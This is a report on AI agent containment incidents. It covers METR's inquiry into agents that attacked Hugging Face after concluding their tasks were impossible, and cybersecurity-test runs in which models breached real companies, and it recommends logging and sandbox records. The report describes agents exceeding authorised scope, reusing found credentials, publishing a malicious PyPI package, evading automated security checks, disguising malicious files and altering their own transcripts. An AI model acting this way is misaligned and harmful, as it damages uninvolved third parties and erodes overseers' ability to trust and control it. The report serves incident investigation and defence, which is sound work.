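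Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in once it was under way. METR found that agents often helped others with no clear benefit to their own task. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of success, often because another agent had asked them to. A few coordinators directed much of the work. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain this behavior, but the inquiry did not cover that training.

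The agents' reasoning also suggests that some knew they were exceeding their limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. METR found many similar remarks, although it checked for awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. It found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

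Some agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate. Another, which had played a central part in the attack, vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. A search of the full dataset found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents frequently discussed how to get past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but they seldom discussed hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were the innocent-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious files and code on Hugging Face. METR warns that its searches could have missed stronger examples of concealment, especially if there were only a few.

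### Tasks that no model had solved

Many of the tasks had no valid solution. The ExploitGym paper estimates that around 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Such tasks were included because it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. In OpenAI's own results, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts.

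The two figures measure different things. A task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible. A model may also have obtained the right flag for an impossible task in some other way, and OpenAI would count that as a correct answer in its figures.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits the transcripts, in which agents typically concluded that their task was impossible and then came across the package server while searching for another way to pass. The spreadsheet and protein tasks in May had led agents to the same server for a similar reason.

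Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. If a third of the tasks were impossible, thousands of agents probably received one, yet only about 1,200 agents in total reached the board. Time seems to have mattered too. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, and some had budgets that let them run for days. The records show that these conditions occurred together, but we can't tell from them how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable.

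### What remained uncertain

Most transcripts were missing some activity, because of resets or because the record stopped early, but the gaps were small on average. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, and METR could not rule out subtler changes it had missed.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of credits, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The count of 700 attackers also comes from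 an AI search of the transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a deceptive contribution to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the contribution was malicious. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on at least a sample of the findings.

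METR could not question or rerun the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. This ruled out testing how the same model would behave in the same situation with a solvable task. OpenAI ran some tests of its own after the incident, and reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT. The report doesn't name the model tested, so it's unclear how far the result applies to the one that led the attack.

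OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than 100, and the public report paraphrases the rest. METR states, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that any redactions it doesn't mention removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also withheld the exact number of agents it had launched, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them the 700 attackers made up.

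### The argument over scope

The seven questions left out some that many people would put first. The researchers could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how good its own investigation was.

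The transcripts METR saw did not cover most of the events before and after the attack. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, and no message-board activity between 26 June and 6 July. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came after the agreed period ended.

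Critics called the inquiry far too small and too narrow. Some argued that it should not be called independent, because OpenAI set the period, controlled the redactions and could decline to invite the researchers back. They wanted something more like an air-accident investigation, in which the investigators decide what to examine and publish.

METR accepted the terms partly because its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it didn't want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about serious incidents. It also valued early access because OpenAI's own investigation was still going on. When METR proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, it told OpenAI that it would be happy to proceed with the data it already had, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer.

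This approach helped METR get more data. Its second draft warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI responded with a far more complete set. The questions and dates in the investigation's scope never changed. A stricter investigator might have insisted on changing both, but without the power to compel access, it might also have received nothing.

METR says that concern about discouraging future cooperation influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. It doesn't say which passages these affected.

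## What should an agent's logs record?

METR's researchers had to estimate when most actions in the Hugging Face attack took place, because the transcripts did not record the times. Developers have to decide what to log before anything goes wrong, so they need to anticipate what investigators will ask.

### From causes to evidence

Aviation investigators often trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an airline's practices and supervision down to a pilot's mistake. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents and sort the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

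System factors are design and development choices that stay the same each time the agent is used, such as its training data, system prompt and harness. A single bad choice can cause a class of incidents, and that choice can be hard to find. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have combined badly.

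Contextual factors, such as a vague instruction, a tool that stops responding, or a web page that contains malicious text, are specific to a particular use of the agent.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. It may overlook an error message (observation), misread what the message means (understanding), choose a poor response (decision-making) or carry out a good one incorrectly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to sort visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

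The Hugging Face attack has possible causes of every type in the framework. Training had rewarded some probing of outside systems, which is a system factor, and the impossible tasks were a contextual factor. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, which the framework would class as a decision-making error.

The framework describes a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task. This description fits containment failures less well, because an agent can cause one while doing exactly what its prompt asks, for example when the operator forgets to switch on a filter. An investigator who starts by looking for the agent's mistake may then blame the model for a fault in the sandbox.

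To test for these causes, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the following:

- activity logs, which hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as a filter in the harness;
- system documentation and access, which includes version histories and, in serious cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun the incident;
- tool information, which covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, and what state it was in before, during and after use.

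Version histories help identify only system factors, and tool information only contextual ones. The model's reasoning, responses and actions can help identify all three types of cause, so the transcript is probably the most useful single record. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an action. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

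They don't expect developers to publish all of this. By default, an incident report would contain the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted activity log. The developer would keep the complete logs and share them with investigators on request.

### What the EchoLeak advisories left out

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data to an outsider, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

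The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues found that they leave gaps under all three headings. Copilot's harness failed to filter out the malicious input or block the confidential output, and outsiders can't tell why because Microsoft has not published the harness's design. The contextual factor was an attacker's email, but it is unclear what such an email had to contain to work.

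The uncertainty about Copilot's cognitive error matters most when choosing a fix. If Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a request from its user, clearer labels showing where each piece of text came from might help. If it recognized that the commands came from someone else and obeyed anyway, clearer labels probably wouldn't help, because the model already had that information and did not act on it.

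Ezell and colleagues list the records that could settle these questions. Activity logs would contain the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's output. Copilot's reasoning, if it produced any, might show how it ranked the hidden commands against the user's request. Records of the defences before and after the fix would help investigators judge whether Microsoft had repaired the cause or only blocked one example of the attack.

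### A record for containment research

Ezell and colleagues wrote about agent incidents in general. Containment investigators need many of the same records, but they also need to know where traffic went and who or what was responsible for it. The table lists the main fields, each with a question that investigators can't reliably answer without it.

| Field | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
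| Run and agent identifiers | Did one agent make 50 requests, or did 50 agents make one each? |
| Exact model version | Did the behaviour begin or end with an update? |
| Full prompts | What did the operator permit, and what did it tell the agent about its surroundings? |
| Chain of thought | Did the agent's written reasoning treat the target as off limits? |
| Each tool call and result, with its own time | Which action had the outside effect, and what had the agent learned by then? |
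| Credentials used | Whose authority did the agent use, and how did it get it? |
| Network destinations | Did the traffic reach an outside system, and whose was it? |
| Messages between agents | Did the agent come up with the plan or get it from another agent? |
| Safeguard decisions | Did a classifier miss the action, or flag it and let it through? |
| Human interventions | Did a person approve, redirect or stop the agent? |
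| Reason the run ended | Did the agent stop by choice, reach a limit or crash? |

An agent's logs should record the exact model version behind each response, because developers update models under the same product name and some harnesses switch to a fallback model partway through a run. Investigators who want to replay a run also need settings such as the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words.

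A full prompt includes the system prompt and tool descriptions as well as the user's request. Ezell and colleagues note that an innocuous-looking tool can have malicious instructions in its description. If an agent followed those instructions and the log kept only the user's request, the agent would seem to have acted on its own initiative.

When an agent uses a credential, the log should identify the key or account but not store the password, because stored passwords would make the log worth stealing. It should also record where the credential came from. Ezell and colleagues mention credentials from the user, credentials from the developer and accounts that the agent created. Another source is credentials that the agent finds, as in the Hugging Face attack. The source matters because using a stranger's key goes further than misusing a key from the operator, which may only exceed the agent's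 authorisation.

An agent's logs should record every safeguard decision, including decisions to allow a request. If a log contains only the requests that a classifier blocked, an empty log could mean either that the classifier found nothing wrong or that somebody had switched it off.

An agent's logs should record why a run ended, because the reason can change the verdict on a model. According to Robinson, the newest model in Anthropic's review of its own incidents recognised that it had reached a real system and stopped. An agent that runs out of time just after reaching one looks the same from the outside, because its traffic also stops.

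### Why the transcript is not enough

Most of the records that Ezell and colleagues list come from the agent's own software. Containment research also needs infrastructure logs, partly because a single transcript entry can represent a lot of activity. If an agent writes and starts a program, the transcript may contain one command and one line of output while the program opens thousands of connections. The program may also keep running after the agent has finished.

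The harness can also fail to record some of an agent's actions. UK AISI recently fixed a bug in Inspect, its open-source software for testing models, that could keep agents' commands out of the transcript. Nothing suggests that an agent hid commands deliberately, but researchers who had only the transcript would have had no obvious sign that any were missing.

An agent may also change the record. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered parts of their transcripts. Infrastructure logs protect against this only if they are stored on a system where the agent has no write permission. Preferably, that system should also accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones. A log file inside the sandbox adds little protection, because the agent may be able to alter it too. An agent that gains administrator access could still reach a log server that is poorly separated from the sandbox,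 so the people who run the sandbox should send the logs to a system with different accounts and passwords.

To combine the two records, an investigator has to match each tool call with the connections it caused. This is easiest if both records include the same run identifier. The gateway, the machine through which traffic leaves the sandbox, can add the identifier if each run has its own virtual machine or network address. It shouldn't rely on an identifier the agent supplies, because the agent could get it wrong or copy another agent's.

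Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match tool calls to network connections by time. Suppose 200 agents use one gateway and each opens a connection every ten seconds, which makes 20 connections a second. If the harness's clock and the gateway's clock may differ by up to one second, a tool call could match any connection in a two-second window, or about 40 of them. If the clocks agree to within a hundredth of a second, the window contains 0.4 unrelated connections on average. Matching on destination as well would rule out more connections, unless all the agents are contacting the same server.

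Accurate timestamps are useful even when every connection has an identifier, because they show the order of events. One run may contact the same server hundreds of times, and the order can show whether the agent read a warning before or after it sent the harmful request. Computers' clocks drift, so operators normally synchronise them against a common time source. They should also record the remaining error, so that investigators know when two events are too close together to put in order.

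### One request in three records

An invented example shows how the records fit together. A tester asks an agent to break into Norvale Freight, a haulier that is supposed to exist only inside the sandbox. The prompt describes Norvale as simulated. The transcript shows that at 14:02:11 the agent sent a request to Norvale's booking system to change a delivery date, and the system replied "date changed". The network log shows that a connection from the same run at the same second went to an address belonging to a real haulier with a similar name.

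| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | The tester told the agent that Norvale was simulated | Whether the simulation existed, and what the agent did |
| Transcript alone | The agent asked for the date to be changed and received a confirmation | Whether the reply came from a simulation or a real company |
| Network log alone | The run's virtual machine contacted a real company | Whether the agent or a background program made the connection, and what it sent |
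| Transcript and network log | The agent's request very probably reached the real company | What the tester had told the agent about the target |
| All three | The agent acted on a real company that its prompt had described as simulated | Whether the agent believed the prompt, and why the connection was open |

The transcript by itself would look like a good test result, because the agent received a target, got into it and changed a record, as the tester had asked. A reviewer searching thousands of transcripts for containment failures could easily miss it. A reviewer with only the network log might make the opposite mistake, because the log looks like an attack on a stranger's computer by an agent that had ignored its instructions.

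The transcript has the name of a website, while the network log has a numerical address. To connect them, an investigator needs a record of the lookup that turned the name into that address at the time. Repeating the lookup months later might give a different answer, because companies move to new addresses and their old ones are reassigned. Many small companies also share an address with other customers of the same hosting firm, in which case the address alone would not identify the company whose site the agent contacted.

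Even with all three records, researchers would have more work to do. The reply "date changed" is good evidence that the request succeeded, but only the haulier's own database can confirm it. The configuration record would show whether the tester had meant to block outside connections. If so, this would count as a missing boundary. If the agent's reasoning contains "the simulated booking system accepted the change", the agent probably believed the prompt. If the agent remarked that the company looks real, developers need to look at the model as well as the sandbox.

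Anthropic's misconfigured tests were similar, because the prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Robinson reports that models told they were in a simulation kept reasoning as if they were, even when the evidence pointed to real systems.

### What existing formats cover

Developers can start from existing log formats. Inspect has a detailed one, which UK AISI documents in *inspect_ai.log* and *inspect_ai.event*. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces about its own operation, has conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model.

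Inspect suits research, while OpenTelemetry mainly helps engineers keep a product running. Comparing the two on the fields that containment research needs makes the difference clear.

| Field | Inspect | OpenTelemetry's conventions for model and tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent identifiers | Yes, down to each attempt at a task | Conversation and agent identifiers, where available |
| Exact model version | Model name, and any switch to a fallback model | Names of the model requested and the model that replied |
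| Full prompts | Yes | Off by default |
| Chain of thought | Within the model's output, if the provider supplies it | Off by default, like all model output |
| Tool calls and results, with times | Yes, with start and finish | Timed, but the contents are off by default |
| Credentials used | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Network destinations | No dedicated field | Only the address of the server that hosts the model |
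| Messages between agents | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Safeguard decisions | Decisions to approve, modify or reject a tool call | No dedicated field |
| Human interventions | Approvals, operator stops and changes of settings | No dedicated field |
| Reason the run ended | A limit, an error or normal completion | Why each model response stopped, and any error |

Inspect records most of the items on the list and some other useful details. It logs which version of the test's code ran and whether that code had uncommitted changes. If an operator changes a setting during a run, it logs who changed it, when and why. It also records who later edits a log's labels, and when. Inspect only tracks edits made with its own functions, so a separate protected copy of the log is still worth keeping.

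The main gap in Inspect's logs is in recording what crosses the sandbox boundary. Its event for activity inside the sandbox includes the command and its output but has no field for the destination of a connection or the credential used. An investigator may be able to work out both from the command, but not if a program chose the destination itself. The event also cuts input and output to 100 lines, so if an agent printed 10,000 lines of customer data, that entry would not show how much the agent had seen. Inspect allows custom entries, so a test team could add a summary of network traffic to each log.

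OpenTelemetry's gaps are mostly deliberate. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. It also cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access controls. These defaults are sensible for a company whose engineers only need to know why its chatbot is slow. An investigator would see which tools an agent used and when, but not what the agent sent to those tools or received from them.

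To get round this, the conventions let a company store the sensitive content separately, under stricter access rules, and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this approach for production systems with a lot of sensitive data. It would suit containment research well, since engineers could use the timings every day while the contents stayed locked until an incident. However, as of April 2026, the page still listed a common way to record those references as a task to be done.

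In an OpenTelemetry span for a model call, "server.address" is the address of the server that hosts the model. An investigator could mistake it for the address of a place the agent contacted. A search of that field for outside targets would find only the AI provider.

Neither format fully records an agent's authority. TinyFish's company newsletter *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that OpenTelemetry identifies the software that ran but not who authorised the agent or under what constraints. This information is directly relevant when an agent exceeds its authorisation. Inspect stores the prompt, which often contains some of this information, but an agreement between a developer and an outside tester will usually be in a separate document.

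A common format would also make it easier for outsiders to check a developer's analysis. Transluce's *Inspect*, for example, explains how to load Inspect logs into Docent, Transluce's software for studying agents' transcripts. OpenTelemetry's conventions might eventually help in the same way with commercial agents, but they are less settled. The page on model calls and its companion, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, both had the status "Development". According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project now maintains the conventions in a separate repository.

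### How long to keep the records

A complete log is no use if the developer deletes it before anyone discovers the incident. Ezell and colleagues found that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The terms may have changed since, and they applied to customers' data rather than to Anthropic's own tests.

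Keeping logs for thirty days would not have been enough for the Hugging Face investigation. By the time OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, it would have lost all its records of the first episodes in May. Outsiders usually learn of incidents even later, and the median delay in Manifold Security's ledger is 70 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which they kept no inputs or outputs unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases and suggest strict rules on who qualifies for such contracts. The customer may have its own logs, but under OpenTelemetry's defaults they would omit the prompts and the contents of tool calls. An agent could then affect a third party's server without leaving a complete transcript anywhere.

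Storage cost is a weaker objection to keeping full logs than it used to be, at least for tests. UK AISI's *Log Files* warns that Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, and by default Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. Much of the bulk is repetition, because the harness sends the whole conversation so far each time it calls the model. If a run has 1,000 calls and each adds one message, a log that stores every call in full contains 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 messages, only 1,000 of them distinct.

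Inspect can now store each message once and refer back to it. UK AISI reports that this and better compression make logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, with a much greater reduction for long tasks.

By a rough estimate, the text itself is manageable to store. At four characters per token, a transcript of 5 million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes. At that length, the 1,196 transcripts that METR received on its third visit would take up about 24 gigabytes, and even 300,000 test runs would need only about 6 terabytes before compression. Cost is a more serious obstacle for consumer products, which produce far more text, and for full copies of network traffic, which are far larger than lists of connections.

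Developers could also keep the riskiest records for longer. Ezell and colleagues suggest this for agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases from users' accounts or come across material about weapons, even if nobody has reported an incident. To study containment, developers could do the same for tests of hacking ability, runs with safeguard classifiers switched off and runs with a live internet connection.

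Investigators need records of runs that raised no alarm as well as those that did. Uneventful runs provide a comparison, and some will turn out to contain incidents that the alarms missed. A developer could delete most full transcripts on schedule but keep a random sample, along with a short entry for every run that gives its identifiers, model version, length and reason for ending.

A legal duty to preserve logs can interrupt a deletion schedule, but often too late. Robinson explains that in the United States, organisations may have to preserve relevant agent logs once they can reasonably anticipate litigation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, courts can act if a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, although the most serious sanctions require intent to deprive the other side of them. If nobody has noticed an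 incident, the organisation won't anticipate litigation over it and will keep deleting logs on schedule.

Organisations affected by a containment failure also delete logs on a schedule, and may do so before they learn of the failure. Neither of the two that Anthropic had contacted by the time of its disclosure had detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach a third. These organisations' logs may be the only independent record of what an agent changed on their servers. A developer that finds a containment failure should ask them to preserve those logs straight away, even if its own investigation has barely begun.

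## What should be recorded about the sandbox?

Logs show what an agent did, but the same request can be routine work or an intrusion, depending on the sandbox it came from. A configuration record supplies that background. It has to keep three descriptions of the sandbox apart:

- what the operator intended;
- what was actually running;
- what the prompt told the agent.

A missing boundary is a mismatch between what the operator intended and what was running. If the prompt doesn't match the running sandbox, an agent can mistake a real company for part of the exercise, as in the Norvale example. If the operator has a limit in mind but leaves it out of the prompt, the agent can cross that limit without disobeying any instruction. AISI's test had this gap. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks to attack and several systems to avoid, but didn't say which uses of the internet were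 permitted.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth on 9 September. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, a company that simulates computer networks on which developers test their models. Every prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but all the environments were connected to the internet. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

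Irregular invented a company for the test of Claude Opus 4.7 without realising that a real website used the same name. In four runs, agents attacked the real company. They took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had found.

Anthropic's two posts differ on what came before these attacks. The July post mentions difficulty in reaching the simulated target, which suggests a broken test. In the September post, the agent attacks that target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, so the test seems to have been hard rather than broken. Both accounts may be accurate, because the September post concentrates on one of the four runs.

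Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to reach its fictional target. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's live database. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was the solution the test's designers intended. If it was, the test called for an action that becomes a real attack unless the simulation is sealed.

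An internal research model was still working when its target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down. The model searched for the machine, scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to end the task seven more times. It also entered a third party's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when its token budget ran out.

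In these last two cases, the network was only part of the mismatch. The agent was working on a task that had become impossible, and in January it also had no working way to stop. A record for the internal research model's run might look like this:

| | Intended | Actual | Told to the agent | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | Open, by way of the target machines | None available | When the path opened, and who last checked it |
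| Target | A simulated machine | Shut down after 24 hours, before the run ended | To retrieve a flag from it | Who chose the 24-hour limit, and whether the prompt mentioned it |
| Scope | The simulated systems only | Nothing kept the agent to them | Nothing about which systems were in scope | Whether Anthropic and Irregular had agreed the scope in writing |

### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

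The "intended" column is less certain than it looks because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, may have intended different things. Anthropic's July post attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but elsewhere to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular deliberately allowed access while Anthropic assumed it was blocked, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that both companies wanted it blocked and somebody made a mistake.

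Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* doesn't settle the question. It describes the access as unintentional but adds that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Irregular also promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with customers, to prevent future misunderstandings. If each company wrote a dated statement of its intent before the test, researchers could tell which explanation is right.

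Dated records would also have made the incidents easier to find. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and identified the first three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic had selected these runs with an AI-assisted search that missed another set of transcripts. It found the January incident in that set only in August, while gathering material for METR.

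Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The review found no other cases of similar or greater severity. A configuration record for each run could have shown directly which runs had internet access. Transcripts can miss an open connection, because it leaves no trace there unless the agent uses or mentions it.

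The January run and the internal research model's run used the same path to the internet. The internal model's run took place in April or later, so the path was open on at least two occasions some months apart. With a history of changes, an investigator could tell whether the path had stayed open between the two runs and list every run exposed to it.

### Four developers and one environment

Irregular ran tests for other developers too. Anthropic told the company about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. As in Anthropic's tests, the model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access.

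Meta's case became public the next day. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026).

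Google's case became public on 18 September, although the tests had taken place in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that a fictional company again shared its name with a real one. In one run, Google's Gemini model guessed a password and entered the real company's service. In two others, it entered two more companies' systems using login details it had found in public repositories. Google said the model stopped each time after identifying the service as real. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told the developers in late July, but they disclosed separately.

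Counting each developer's failure as a separate sandbox failure can be misleading when developers share a sandbox. Somebody who followed the news over those seven weeks could easily have made this mistake and concluded that four sandboxes had failed. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten developers each use their own sandbox, and each sandbox has a 5% chance of being left open. Four or more would be open at once only about one time in 1,000, so an observer who saw four failures would reasonably decide that 5% was far too low and that the true figure was nearer 40%. But if all ten developers rent the same sandbox, there is a 5% chance that all of them are exposed together, and four failures would be weak evidence that sandboxes in general are badly built.

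The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures. Irregular goes further, describing the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they arose from a single scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects this, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

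Woodward is right, and Irregular's account is also too narrow. Its single scenario explains only the attacks on the company with the matching name. Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the January run used another challenge. They all shared the same environment and its open connection.

How to count incidents depends on the question. The disclosures provide roughly one observation of how often test environments are left open, but many more of what models do when one is, since several models encountered the same gap. Adding up the developers' figures could overstate the number of victims, because Irregular reports that different models targeted the same real domain. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may therefore each have disclosed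 an attack on the same company, but none has named it.

Each developer could have tested whether the environment was sealed before running a model in it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

### What belongs in the record

The record should begin with who ran the environment, who could change it, and an identifier for the exact version. If Irregular's customers had all recorded the same identifier, an investigator comparing their reports would have seen that they involved the same environment. The identifier has to change whenever the settings do. Irregular's tests involve at least thousands of simulations, often with different parameters, so a single description of a test may be wrong for many of its runs.

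The record should list the outbound network access permitted for every machine in the environment, including the targets. Among Anthropic's agents, Opus 4.7 reached the internet through a direct connection, the internal research model through its target machines, and Mythos 5 with credentials it found inside the exercise. A record of the agent's own machine would have covered only Opus 4.7's connection.

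Recording only whether the sandbox had internet access is too coarse, because some tests need a connection. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that a hacking test without internet access may no longer represent a realistic risk, since real attackers normally have it. When an operator allows access for this reason, the record should include the purpose and the permitted destinations, so that researchers can later distinguish authorised from unauthorised traffic.

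The record should list shared services, because a sealed sandbox may still connect to something that is not sealed, as happened with OpenAI's package server. Shared services can also connect agents that are supposed to work alone, so the record should state how many agents ran at once, what separated them and which services they had in common. Agents in separate sandboxes may still affect each other if they can reach the public internet. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. Researchers could not work out where that token came from using a record of only one agent's run.

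The record should list the accounts and keys available to the agent and what each one gives access to. Designers of hacking tests often plant credentials for the agent to find, and someone needs to check that these work only inside the simulation. Anthropic now asks its partners to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment.

The entry for each target should state whether it is live or simulated, and when somebody last checked that a fictional name had no real counterpart. Irregular attributes the matching name to human oversight, but it also notes that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains appear all the time. Woodward points out that these explanations imply, respectively, a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and that Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would fix only the last. Comparing the date of the original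 check with the date the real domain was registered would do much to show which explanation applies.

The record should also state whether the task can be solved, how this was established, and what solution its designers intended. In the Hugging Face attack, agents turned to outside systems after concluding that their tasks were impossible. A task can also become impossible during a run, so the record should list the time and token budget alongside how long the target will be available. If a run may last longer than 24 hours and its target may not, a reviewer can then see the problem before the run starts. The mechanism for giving up should be tested separately. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript and offered it a command for ending the task, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

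An operator should record which safeguard classifiers were on and who decided to switch off the others. Operators can rarely leave them on in hacking tests. Anthropic ran three of its classifiers on the transcripts of its first three incidents, and each flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions themselves describe an attack. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about its incident and raised, among other things, how the company authorises reduced guardrails during tests.

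The record should state what share of runs a monitor covered, whether it saw network traffic as well as transcripts, whether it could stop a run, and whether it had been given the scope of the exercise. Recording only that monitoring was on would be nearly useless. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but in general it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of runs would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs involved in its incidents. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so a monitor that hasn't been given the scope will flag nearly everything.

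The prompt should be recorded word for word, because small differences in wording matter. Irregular stresses that its instructions gave models the target's internal addresses and never told them to attack the real domain, while Anthropic stresses that its prompts set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true of the same prompt, but they suggest different degrees of fault.

Anthropic now wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the sandbox, whereas a claim becomes false and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated.

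### Recording what was running

A settings file is weak evidence of how the sandbox was actually set up, because it contains the settings somebody requested. The file for Irregular's environment might have looked correct throughout. A test from inside the sandbox provides better evidence. Just before the run, a script on each machine tries to contact a harmless outside address, and the result and time are recorded. Anthropic's new rules require partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close human supervision and without internet access.

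Checks like these have to be automatic. Irregular usually completes a round of tests in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to fill in forms for thousands of runs. The software that builds the environment could record most entries. People would still have to write down what they intended, but they could do that once per test and update it when something changed.

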